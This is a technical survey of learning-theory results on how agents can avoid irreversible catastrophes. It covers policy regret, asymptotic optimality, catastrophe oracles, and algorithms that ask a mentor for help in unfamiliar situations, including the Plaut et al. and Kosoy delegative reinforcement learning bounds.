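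Ordinary regret against an adaptive adversary has the same weakness. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) construct an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. If the learner starts with a particular bad action, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0. The learner's regret is zero either way, because all actions have the same loss within any round. Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what the comparator would have lost if it had acted from the beginning. If the learner starts with the bad action with probability p, its policy regret over T rounds is about pT. They also note that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking the adversary into making every action bad.

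Policy regret can be sublinear if the adversary reacts only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds and treats the batch's average loss as a single observation. Actions from earlier batches can affect only the first m rounds of the current one. When the learner chooses among a fixed number of actions and sees only the loss of the one it took, its policy regret over T rounds then grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. This guarantee also relies on recoverability, because any mistake stops affecting losses after m rounds.

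Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the agent and its comparator, a mentor, in the same state and running them separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

### Guaranteed optimality requires trying everything

A standard that judges an agent only from its current state ignores past mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this seemingly lenient standard is dangerous if the agent must meet it in every environment that a computer could simulate. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. They prove that in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up, such an agent will try every computable way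 of acting, for any number of steps, infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions five times in a recurring situation and then never again.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, and pays the maximum reward forever after it.
3. Since the agent never makes a sixth attempt, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
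4. In the second environment it therefore keeps passing up permanent maximum reward, so it does not approach optimality there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The argument relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's expected future reward in the real environment does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. If it did, the agent would lose nothing by ignoring the sixth attempt. The asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption.

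If some sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with a probability of at most about 0.004%, and that probability goes to zero as the attempts continue. The only alternative is that the agent runs out of opportunities to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it "incapacitated". They argue that an autopilot that could no longer crash would have lost much of its control, though they accept that the term does not fit a chess program. The theorem holds for any event, so it also applies to an agent destroying something else.

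The result doesn't specify when any of this will happen, and it depends heavily on requiring the agent to do well in every environment. The second environment in the proof is far-fetched, and an agent that was willing to do badly in such worlds would not have to test for them. Cohen and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should aim for something other than asymptotic optimality. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tried it and accepted that he might be missing out.

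They are more critical of the assumption that every state stays reachable. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is not quite Gaussian. But an algorithm designed on the assumption that it can recover from any action has no reason to avoid the ones it can't recover from, so it may fail catastrophically.

### Knowing in advance what is safe

An agent that does not try everything needs a reason to leave some actions untried. A Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment before the agent has seen any data, can provide one. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either never gives a reward or starts giving 1 at some unknown time and continues forever. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to "never". If it tries the second action at step 100 and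 gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The agent values each step 10% less than the one before, so it would lose a tenth of its expected future reward on another failed attempt. It therefore never tries the second action again, even if that action would have started giving rewards at step 101.

That is the drawback of caution in a harmless environment. In a dangerous one, an agent may avoid traps or be drawn into them, depending on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make this point in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* about AIXI, an idealized agent that considers all computable environments and maximizes expected reward. In Heaven or Hell, a prior that favours the wrong world sends the agent straight to Hell.

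The knowledge can also be more direct. In constrained Markov decision processes, an agent maximizes reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Some work assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. Other results allow the limits to be unknown at first, but in their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues point out that two of these results make other strong assumptions. They assume that the agent starts with a policy that keeps harm below the limit by some margin, that it observes the safety cost of its actions, and that the environment resets periodically.

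These assumptions are reasonable for a factory robot that can stop and whose sensors measure how hard it presses. They are harder to justify for rare disasters, because we observe only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. In Heaven or Hell, a safe policy is already the solution, so if we assume the learner has one, it has nothing left to learn.

### Getting help from outside

The remaining option is to have someone else supply the missing knowledge while the agent learns. Ebtekar and Cohen think some outside guidance is unavoidable in fully general environments, because an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own. A mentor who knows the right action solves Heaven or Hell with a single answer. But the mentor must be available before the agent acts, and usually the agent is guaranteed only to perform close to the mentor's level, which may be below the optimum. The agent also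 has to know when to ask, and Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions it must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

An agent can also get help before it acts. In *learning with catastrophes*, first posted in 2016, Christiano assumes an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, that can look at a transcript of observations and actions and decide whether it is catastrophic. The oracle can judge transcripts of events that never happened, so the agent can learn about a disaster without causing one. Once the agent is acting in the real world, it has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The agent should earn as much reward as the best of the policies in some class that never make a catastrophic decision.

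With unlimited access to the oracle, Christiano can "harden" any online learning algorithm by repeating two steps before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and look for a catastrophic transcript.
2. If there is one, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start again.

If the learner is competent, the process ends after adding a limited number of transcripts, at most the time the learner needs to find a catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. The guarantee does not require the real environment to resemble past ones, because the search covers every sequence of observations an environment could send. This also makes the search impractical. If the environment can send any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences to check.

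Christiano's substitute is adversarial training, in which a second AI system plays the role of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent proceeds to a real episode once it has survived N games in a row. The guarantee is now weak, because an agent that fails one game in 1,000 on average will still survive 1,000 in a row 37% of the time. Christiano thinks the approach has serious problems and cannot work alone, but could be combined with others.

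Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. A commenter objects that no such policy exists if the oracle judges only by outcomes, because an environment could produce the catastrophic outcome whatever the agent did. Christiano's definition largely avoids this problem, since a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. But the oracle must then be able to recognize a bad decision, and if it can't tell which action leads to Hell, it can't mark either choice as a mistake. For powerful systems, whose harmful actions might look innocent to a person, Christiano wants the oracle to be a human-AI team that is more competent than the system in training.

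Another early attempt replaces the exhaustive search with occasional checks. In each round, an adversary sets the reward and the risk of catastrophe for each of K actions, and the learner picks one. It can check the action, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing and does no harm. Otherwise it takes the action, receives no feedback, and scores the reward minus risk/τ, where the tolerance τ might be as small as 10^(−20). Because penalties can reach 1/τ, a standard regret bound would be useless here.

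The solution is to check risky actions more often, and to check every time if the risk is above a cutoff. The learner then never takes an action whose risk is above the cutoff, so the analysis can cap the penalty. Both the regret and the number of checks grow like T^(5/6), regardless of τ. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, each is 100,000 over a million rounds.

This result relies on two kinds of prior knowledge. First, the learner needs estimates of how often to check. These must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant multiple of the ideal total. With τ = 10^(−20) and a million rounds, the cutoff is a risk of about 10^(−19), so if the estimates are too coarse to separate a risk that small from zero, the learner would check almost every round. It is unclear where such precise estimates would come from. Second, one action must be free of risk in every round.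 A robot arm can usually just stop moving, but a self-driving car in fast traffic may have no such option.

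## The case for asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that follows an ordinary online learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as its mentor, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero.

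For example, a hospital system might examine spots on chest X-rays and decide whether to ignore each one or order a biopsy. The mentor is a radiologist, and a catastrophe is a wrong decision that kills a patient. For simplicity, the system at first sees only the size of each spot.

### Scoring an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe

In each round the agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who then acts in its place. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This holds even if the rounds aren't independent, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier rounds having been safe. Payoffs may also change over time, and an adaptive adversary may choose them.

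The agent never observes a payoff. In a hospital, for example, doctors learn whether a patient died but not how risky the decision was. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's action in rounds where it asks. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.

Suppose the radiologist has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error on each X-ray, and the system has a two-in-a-million chance. Over 10,000 X-rays, the radiologist has a 99.0% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the system has a 98.0% chance. The regret R is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, which is about 0.01. More generally, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the mentor's chance multiplied by e^(−R).

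Plaut and colleagues use logarithms because a plain difference between the probabilities can be small even when the system does badly. In a long enough run, even the radiologist's chance of never making a fatal error may approach zero, and the difference would then approach zero too.

Regret of √T over T rounds is good by ordinary standards but useless here. Over 10,000 rounds it comes to 100, which would leave the agent with e^(−100) times the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, or practically zero. Even if total regret stayed at 1 however long the run, the agent would have only 37% of the mentor's chance, so total regret has to go to zero as T grows.

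In their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues explain that total regret shrinks as the planned length of the run increases, even though regret against an optimal mentor can never fall during a run. An agent set up for a million rounds has a lower total regret than one set up for a thousand, because it applies a stricter standard of familiarity and can ask more questions.

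The mentor's payoff must also never fall below some positive number μ₀. In practice, Plaut and colleagues want μ₀ to be close to 1. They suggest that if nobody can perform a high-stakes task safely, perhaps we shouldn't give it to an AI system.

### Local generalization

An agent will rarely see exactly the same X-ray twice, so the mentor's answers are useful only if they carry over to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

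|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current input, x′ is another input, m(x) is the mentor's action for x, and μ is the payoff. The right-hand side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant L. Both payoffs on the left are for the current input, so the formula compares the mentor's action for x with the action the mentor would take for x′. If the radiologist ignored a 3 mm spot and L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying that decision for a 3.1 mm spot changes the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

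The assumption also limits the harm from mistakes near the size at which the radiologist switches from ignoring spots to ordering biopsies. Two spots on either side of that size can be almost identical and still get different answers, so the formula requires both actions to be about equally safe there.

Local generalization follows from a more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity, if the mentor is optimal. Lipschitz continuity means the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. At 3 mm, the radiologist's choice was at least as safe as the alternative. At 3.1 mm, the choice may be less safe by up to 0.1 × L and the alternative safer by up to the same amount, so the choice can be worse than the alternative by at most 0.2 × L. Local generalization therefore holds with the constant 2L.

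Sudden jumps in risk are harder to handle. If spots became dangerous as soon as they exceeded 3 mm, the radiologist's decision about a 3 mm spot would be a poor guide to a 3.1 mm one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better way of encoding the X-rays as numbers would place these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or the value of L. It only needs to compute how far the current input is from the nearest relevant example.

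This moves much of the difficulty into the distance measure. A measure that separates dangerous spots from harmless ones of nearly the same size already contains some of the radiologist's knowledge. Plaut and colleagues accept that recognizing unfamiliar inputs is difficult, but argue it is easier than constructing the right encoding in full.

### Why a perfect mentor is not enough

An agent can have a flawless mentor and local generalization and still fail, if the mentor's policy is too irregular. Let q be the largest number of queries that an algorithm makes in expectation in any environment. Plaut and colleagues prove that its expected regret in the worst environment is at least of order

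L · √(T / (q + 1))

If q grows more slowly than T, this goes to infinity, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero even when the mentor never causes one. An agent must therefore ask the mentor in some fixed share of rounds forever or face almost certain catastrophe in the worst case. The result holds even for i.i.d. inputs and payoffs that never change, so it doesn't depend on a clever adversary.

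The proof constructs a bad environment. Let the size of a spot be a number between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely:

1. Divide the sizes into f sections of equal width.
2. Toss a coin for each section to decide whether ignoring the spot or ordering a biopsy is the right action there. The right action has a payoff of 1.
3. Let the payoff of the wrong action be 1 at the edges of the section and fall at a rate of L to its lowest value, 1 − L/(2f), in the middle.

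Both actions are perfectly safe at the border between two sections, so the right action can change there without violating local generalization. The coin tosses are independent, so asking the mentor in one section teaches the system nothing about any other. In a section where it has never asked the mentor, the system can only guess, and it is wrong half the time on average.

The number of sections can be neither too large nor too small. If there are as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess adds so little regret that the total is only about L/8, however long the run is. If there are very few sections, the system can ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections, f, to √(qT), which lies between the number of queries and the number of rounds.

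Suppose L is 1 and the system makes 10,000 queries in a million rounds. There are then 100,000 sections, and at least 90% never get a query. A wrong guess adds at most five in a million to the risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. But the system makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 32%. If the number of queries grows in proportion to √T, the system makes 100,000 queries in 100 million rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 2%.

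The mentor policies in this construction form a class whose VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as the run gets longer. Real radiologists don't have 100,000 unrelated rules for 100,000 narrow ranges of size. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the policies the mentor might follow.

### The algorithm

The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. One of two further conditions must also hold:

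- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the adversary may choose any inputs.
- The class has finite VC dimension and the adversary is smoothed.

Ordinary online learning relies on the same two conditions. For the X-ray system, the class might contain every rule of the form "order a biopsy if the spot is at least this large". These are threshold rules, so the theorem applies if the spot sizes come from spread-out distributions.

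The agent uses Hedge, which needs a finite list of policies, so it first replaces the class with a list that approximates it. For threshold rules, a grid of evenly spaced cutoffs is enough. Each round then goes like this:

1. With probability p, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every listed policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
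3. The agent looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a distance r, it asks the mentor and stores the input together with the answer.
4. If there is one within that distance, the agent takes the proposed action.

Suppose r is 0.1 mm and the chosen policy proposes ignoring a 3.1 mm spot. If the radiologist ignored a 3.05 mm spot earlier, the system ignores this one too. If the only similar spot in its memory is one the radiologist sent for biopsy, the system asks. Familiarity therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the input. The system can still ask about a common kind of spot if it proposes something the radiologist has never done in such a case.

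The random queries give Hedge a fair sample of the inputs. Each one is independent of everything before it, so even an adaptive adversary can't arrange for the agent to ask only about easy cases. The queries in step 3 limit the damage from any single mistake.

### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

The proof bounds the number of rounds in which the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and how bad each such mistake can be. Both bounds depend on a small number ε, which the designer chooses. The agent queries at random with probability p = 1/√(εT), and the distance limit is r = ε^(1/n), where n is the number of input dimensions. For the system that sees only the size of a spot, n is 1.

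Plaut and colleagues bound the number of mistakes with a 2024 theorem about the version of Hedge that learns only from random queries. With N policies on the list, this version makes, in expectation, at most (ln N)/p² = εT · ln N more mistakes than the best policy on the list.

The best listed policy may also make mistakes, because the mentor's exact policy may not be on the list. If the class has VC dimension d, some list of at most (41/ε)^d policies includes one that disagrees with the mentor on at most a share ε of all possible inputs. A smoothed adversary can make these inputs at most 1/σ times as likely, so that policy makes at most εT/σ mistakes on average. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, some list of at most (eT/d)^d policies includes one that agrees with the mentor on every input that comes up. In both cases, the agent's expected number of mistakes is at most of order (d/σ)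 · εT · log T, with σ omitted in the Littlestone case.

The payoff lost to a mistake is easier to bound. If the agent acts without asking, it has a stored example within distance r for which the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, the action's payoff is at most L · r below the mentor's.

Multiplying the two bounds gives the total regret. A smaller ε makes mistakes both rarer and cheaper, but it requires more queries. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which makes the expected regret at most of order

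(dL / (σμ₀)) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

Total regret goes to zero as T grows. In one dimension, ignoring the logarithm, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/3) while the risk each one adds shrinks like T^(−2/3), so total regret shrinks like T^(−1/3). If we also ignore constants, a million X-rays would lead to about 100 mistakes, each adding at most L/10,000 to the risk.

The agent keeps making mistakes, and makes more of them in longer runs, but it avoids catastrophe because it acts alone only where a mistake can do little harm. Hedge on its own doesn't provide this protection.

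### How often the agent asks

In T rounds, the system makes about pT = √(T/ε) random queries. Queries about unfamiliar inputs are harder to count, because an input can be unfamiliar even if the system has already asked about another one within distance r. Suppose the system is about to ignore a 5 mm spot but finds no similar spot that the radiologist ignored, so it asks. The radiologist orders a biopsy. If the system is later about to ignore a 5.01 mm spot, it still has no example of a similar spot that the radiologist ignored, so it asks again.

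Plaut and colleagues therefore count two cases separately. When the proposed action was wrong, as with these two spots, the bound on mistakes already covers the round in which the agent asks. When the proposed action was right, the agent stores an example that makes the same proposal familiar for nearby inputs. Such queries with the same answer must therefore be more than r apart, so only a limited number fit into the input space. That number is of order D^n/ε, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs in the run.

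With the chosen value of ε, the expected total is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + E[D^n])

where E[D^n] is the expected value of D^n. Because this grows more slowly than T, the share of rounds with a query goes to zero. In one dimension, the random queries grow like T^(5/6) and those about unfamiliar inputs only like T^(2/3), so most of the radiologist's work comes from random checks.

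Both rates get worse as the input gains dimensions. If the input consists of a spot's size, density and two coordinates, then n is 4, regret shrinks like T^(−1/9), and queries grow like T^(17/18). Doubling the width of the input space can also multiply the second term of the query bound by 2^n, which is 16 here.

With more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action. Both bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

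The algorithm uses the length of the run, T, to set ε. Plaut and colleagues say that T need not be known in advance, because a standard trick is to restart the algorithm with double the planned length whenever the run exceeds it. This works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary regret, because early mistakes stay in the total. If the first planned run is short, the guarantee levels off at a constant instead of going to zero, though a long first run can make that constant small.

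The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the regret bound for every set of payoffs that obeys local generalization. The hospital doesn't have to decide in advance whether a catastrophe means a missed cancer or a fatal biopsy, as long as the radiologist's decisions carry over to similar spots under both definitions.

In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues summarize the result as a general principle. If an agent can learn a class of policies when there is no risk of catastrophe, it can also learn the class when there is, provided it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

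### Dropping an assumption

The principle fails if the agent can't transfer knowledge in this way. Plaut and colleagues prove this with another hidden-section construction, using a simple class of policies. Each policy orders a biopsy for every spot whose size lies between two limits and ignores all others, so the VC dimension is 2. The sizes are again i.i.d. and uniform between 0 and 1. The radiologist orders biopsies for sizes in one narrow section, which could be anywhere in that range, and any departure from the radiologist's decision always causes a catastrophe.

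With 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the system has at most a 10% chance of finding the special section by asking. If it doesn't find it, it can ignore every spot it hasn't asked about, but over a million rounds about ten spots will fall in the special section, and ignoring the first is fatal. It can instead order a biopsy in a section where it hasn't asked, but the chance that this is the right section is about one in 90,000. Either way, the chance of catastrophe is about 90%. As T grows, this chance approaches 100% for any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T.

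The other conditions are more flexible, at least in one dimension. Plaut and colleagues show that a second algorithm can handle threshold rules here even against an adversary that chooses exact inputs, which is impossible in the standard setting:

1. It divides the inputs into buckets of width 1/g.
2. It asks the mentor the first time an input falls in a bucket and reuses the answer for later inputs in that bucket.
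3. Once a bucket has received T/g inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again in a half that contains no earlier query.

If the mentor's action changes at only a few points, leaving at most K stretches with a constant action, the agent's total loss in payoff is at most 2LKT/g², and it makes at most (D + 4)g queries. With g = T^(3/4), the total loss shrinks like 1/√T and the number of queries grows like T^(3/4).

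An adversary can still always pick the midpoint of the interval that could contain the threshold, but these midpoints approach the threshold, where local generalization makes both actions about equally safe. The agent can therefore make many mistakes without much danger. In the standard setting, every mistake adds 1 to the loss, however close the input is to the threshold.

Unlike the main algorithm, this one needs direct access to an encoding that satisfies local generalization. It is also unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against an unrestricted adversary in this way.

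### Earning reward in an environment without resets

In the first paper, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The theorem also compares the agent with the mentor only on the inputs that the agent itself encounters, so it doesn't penalize an agent for ending up in Hell. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues address both limitations. Their agent must earn reward, its actions affect what happens next, it can't leave some states once it enters them, and nobody resets it.

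Suppose the X-ray system now manages one patient over many visits. At each visit, it sees the patient's state and decides whether to wait or operate. The reward is the patient's health, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system waits too long, the cancer may spread until no treatment can help. Regret is the total health the patient would have had if the radiologist had made every decision from the start, minus the total under the system.

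The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which solves one problem using an algorithm for a simpler one. It starts from standard online learning, where the learner finds out the correct action after every round.

The first reduction handles missing feedback. The agent asks the mentor in k of the T rounds on average, chosen at random, and runs a standard algorithm on only those rounds. If the algorithm's regret over k rounds is at most R(k), then the agent's regret over all T rounds is at most (T/k) · R(k), because the k rounds are a random sample.

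The usual bound of about √k would be too weak here. The agent could then make T/√k mistakes, which is at least √T because k can't exceed T. Covering an n-dimensional space with examples at a distance r takes about 1/r^n queries, so r must stay above roughly T^(−1/n) to keep queries below T. In two or more dimensions, the total loss from √T mistakes, each with a loss of T^(−1/n), would not go to zero.

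The agent only has to predict what the mentor would do, and the mentor's policy is in the class. This condition, called realizability, allows much better bounds. R(k) is at most d if the class has Littlestone dimension d, and at most of order d · log k + 1/σ if the class has VC dimension d and the adversary is smoothed. The mentor may still be far from optimal, since realizability only requires its policy to be in the class.

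The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar situations. It works with any algorithm that makes few mistakes, whereas the first paper's proof was specific to one version of Hedge. The regret in avoiding catastrophe is again at most the number of mistakes times L · r. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)), regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) and queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In one dimension, regret shrinks more slowly than in the first paper (T^(−1/4) rather than T^(−1/3)), but queries also grow more slowly (T^(3/4) rather than T^(5/6)).

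The third reduction extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. This is surprising because a system that keeps its patient alive may still leave the patient ill. The reduction works because the algorithm's guarantee holds for all payoffs at once, including those unrelated to death.

### State-based and action-based regret

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues split the regret into two parts by asking what the mentor's actions would earn in the states that the agent reaches:

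- State-based regret is what the mentor earns in its own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

The two parts add up to the total regret. If an agent ends up in Hell, all of its regret is state-based, and comparisons from the agent's current state leave that part out.

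To bound the state-based part, the proof shows that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given group of good states:

1. For each visit, choose any set of states, such as those in which a surgeon can still remove the tumour.
2. Define the payoff of an action as the probability that it leads to a state in the set for the next visit. These payoffs satisfy local generalization if the mentor's action in one state has nearly the same effects as its action in a similar state would have.
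3. The second reduction then applies to these payoffs. It limits the agent's total loss over all visits to some amount R.
4. The mentor's lead over the agent, in the probability of being in a good state, grows at each visit by at most the loss from that visit's action. It therefore never exceeds R.

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most R per visit from being in worse states, or TR in total. The loss from its actions is smaller: at most R if the rewards also satisfy local generalization, and otherwise at most the number of mistakes, which grows like T^(1/(2n+2)) up to a logarithmic factor.

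Total regret had to go to zero in the earlier steps because a bound of TR is sublinear only if R shrinks to zero as T grows. If R stayed at 0.01, the patient could have a 1% chance of becoming incurable early on, and the expected loss would be 1% of the whole run, however long it was.

Putting the three reductions together, the final theorem bounds regret by an amount of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

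The number of queries is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[D^n]). This number and the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds. In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no stored examples at the start and must ask, so it gets the first decision right if its mentor does.

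Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Two earlier papers from 2019 also used outside help to bound regret in such environments, but they assumed a finite number of states, and their bounds grew in proportion to that number. If the number of states is finite, an agent could eventually ask about every one, but a system that reads X-rays can't do this because new images keep arriving.

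Irreversible errors may increase regret only modestly. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained regret with the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for environments that have infinitely many states and in which every error is recoverable. Their agent had no mentor, however, so the similarity shows only that a mentor can make up for being unable to recover from errors.

The conditions on the environment are also stricter than they look. If the theorem assumes only finite VC dimension, the next state must come from a spread-out distribution whatever the agent does. An environment that moves predictably through infinitely many states violates this condition, and the theorem then requires finite Littlestone dimension, a much stronger assumption.

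### Limits and open questions

In a plain-language summary of the first paper, Plaut and colleagues describe its conditions as mild. That is fair for the restriction to learnable classes, which ordinary online learning also needs, but less convincing for the distance measure. In the later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that computing distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one remains a major open problem. Nobody knows whether existing detectors measure a distance that satisfies local generalization. If a detector wrongly treats a dangerous situation as familiar, the system acts without asking the mentor, and the bound on how bad a mistake can be no longer applies.

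They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must compute with a very large list of policies, and its bounds are only barely sublinear when the input has many dimensions. The rates are slow partly because the agent starts with no data and must cover the whole space with queries. A collection of past X-rays with the radiologist's decisions could considerably reduce the number of queries, but the theorems do not yet account for such data. The theorems also assume that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, but an X-ray may not show a patient's medical history.

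If the radiologist misses a certain kind of cancer, the system can miss it too without incurring any regret. It can't detect the error from patients' outcomes, because the algorithm ignores rewards even when they are observable. The proofs also require the mentor to follow one fixed policy from the known class. Two radiologists who take turns and disagree about similar spots would violate this assumption.

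A mentor is not always available, and Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a capable one can be expensive or impractical at scale. The paper on irreversible environments suggests that agents could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. A person who recovers from serious food poisoning will probably be more careful about food afterwards, but an agent in the current model cannot learn such a lesson.

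The first paper also leaves open what could replace local generalization. It avoids Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments, but suggests that it is too early to give up on it. A Bayesian agent doesn't need a measure of distance between situations. It can decide when to ask by checking whether the hypotheses about the world that it still finds plausible disagree about what to do.

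## The case for deferring to a mentor under a Bayesian prior

Several theorems concern a Bayesian agent that defers to a mentor when an action would be disastrous in some world the agent still considers possible. Most assume that the agent's prior contains the true world.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI alignment, calls this approach delegative reinforcement learning. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for environments that never reset and may contain traps. In each round the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. When it delegates, it sees which action the advisor took and what happened next. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it, so the advisor's choices are evidence about the world.

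The advisor must be "sane", which Kosoy defines by two conditions that hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, such as one that leads into a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with a probability of more than ε.

A sane advisor can still be bad at the task. An example is a toy world adapted from Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the forum post that introduced the approach. One of three actions gives a reward of 1, one gives nothing, and one leads to a trap where all later rewards are 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. The advisor takes the best action 10% of the time and the useless one 90% of the time.

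The agent delegates at first because each action is a trap in two of the six worlds. If the advisor takes action 1 and earns nothing, action 1 must be the useless one. The two remaining worlds differ in which of the other actions is the trap, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor takes one of them. On average this takes ten delegations in all. From then on, the agent earns 1 per round, while the advisor alone would average 0.1.

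The general algorithm works like this:

1. At the start of each interval of rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis. This is called posterior sampling.
2. In each round, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take the action under every hypothesis still on the list, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
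3. It updates its beliefs and drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff η.
4. If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that the advisor might take in every remaining world is safe in all of them. Posterior sampling provides exploration, since following the policy for a wrong hypothesis tends to produce evidence against that hypothesis.

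Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by counting the information the agent gains from them. When the agent delegates because an action failed the check, the hypothesis it is following has a probability of at least η and implies that the advisor takes this action more than a fraction ε of the time. Other hypotheses, with a combined probability of at least η, imply that the advisor never takes it. The agent therefore learns an amount of order ηε, on average, from the advisor's choice. It starts with only ln N of uncertainty about which of the N hypotheses is true, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). With 10 hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 2,300, ignoring constants, however long the agent runs.

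With the best choice of η and interval length for a planned horizon of T rounds, regret grows like T^(3/4) and the number of delegations like T^(1/4). (Kosoy discounts later rewards, so T stands for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.) Ignoring constants, a million rounds gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. The constants matter because the regret bound grows roughly like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes the bound a thousand times larger.

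This regret compares the agent with the optimal policy. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent nearly matches its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, as in the toy world. Always delegating would not give the same guarantee, because even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane if no action is dangerous, and copying such an advisor forever gives linear regret.

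### Whether a fixed policy can avoid linear regret

The agent takes calculated risks because it ignores hypotheses that have become improbable. The chance that it ever ignores the true one is at most η(N − 1), or 9% in the example with 10 hypotheses. If that happens, it may take an action that leads into a trap.

A commenter, Tom, raised this kind of problem under the 2017 post. In that version the advisor was a "soft maximizer", which favours better actions but takes every action with some probability, including those that lead to traps. Tom argued that an agent who relies on such an advisor must also have some chance of falling into a trap. A trapped agent loses a fixed amount of reward in every later round, so its expected regret would grow linearly.

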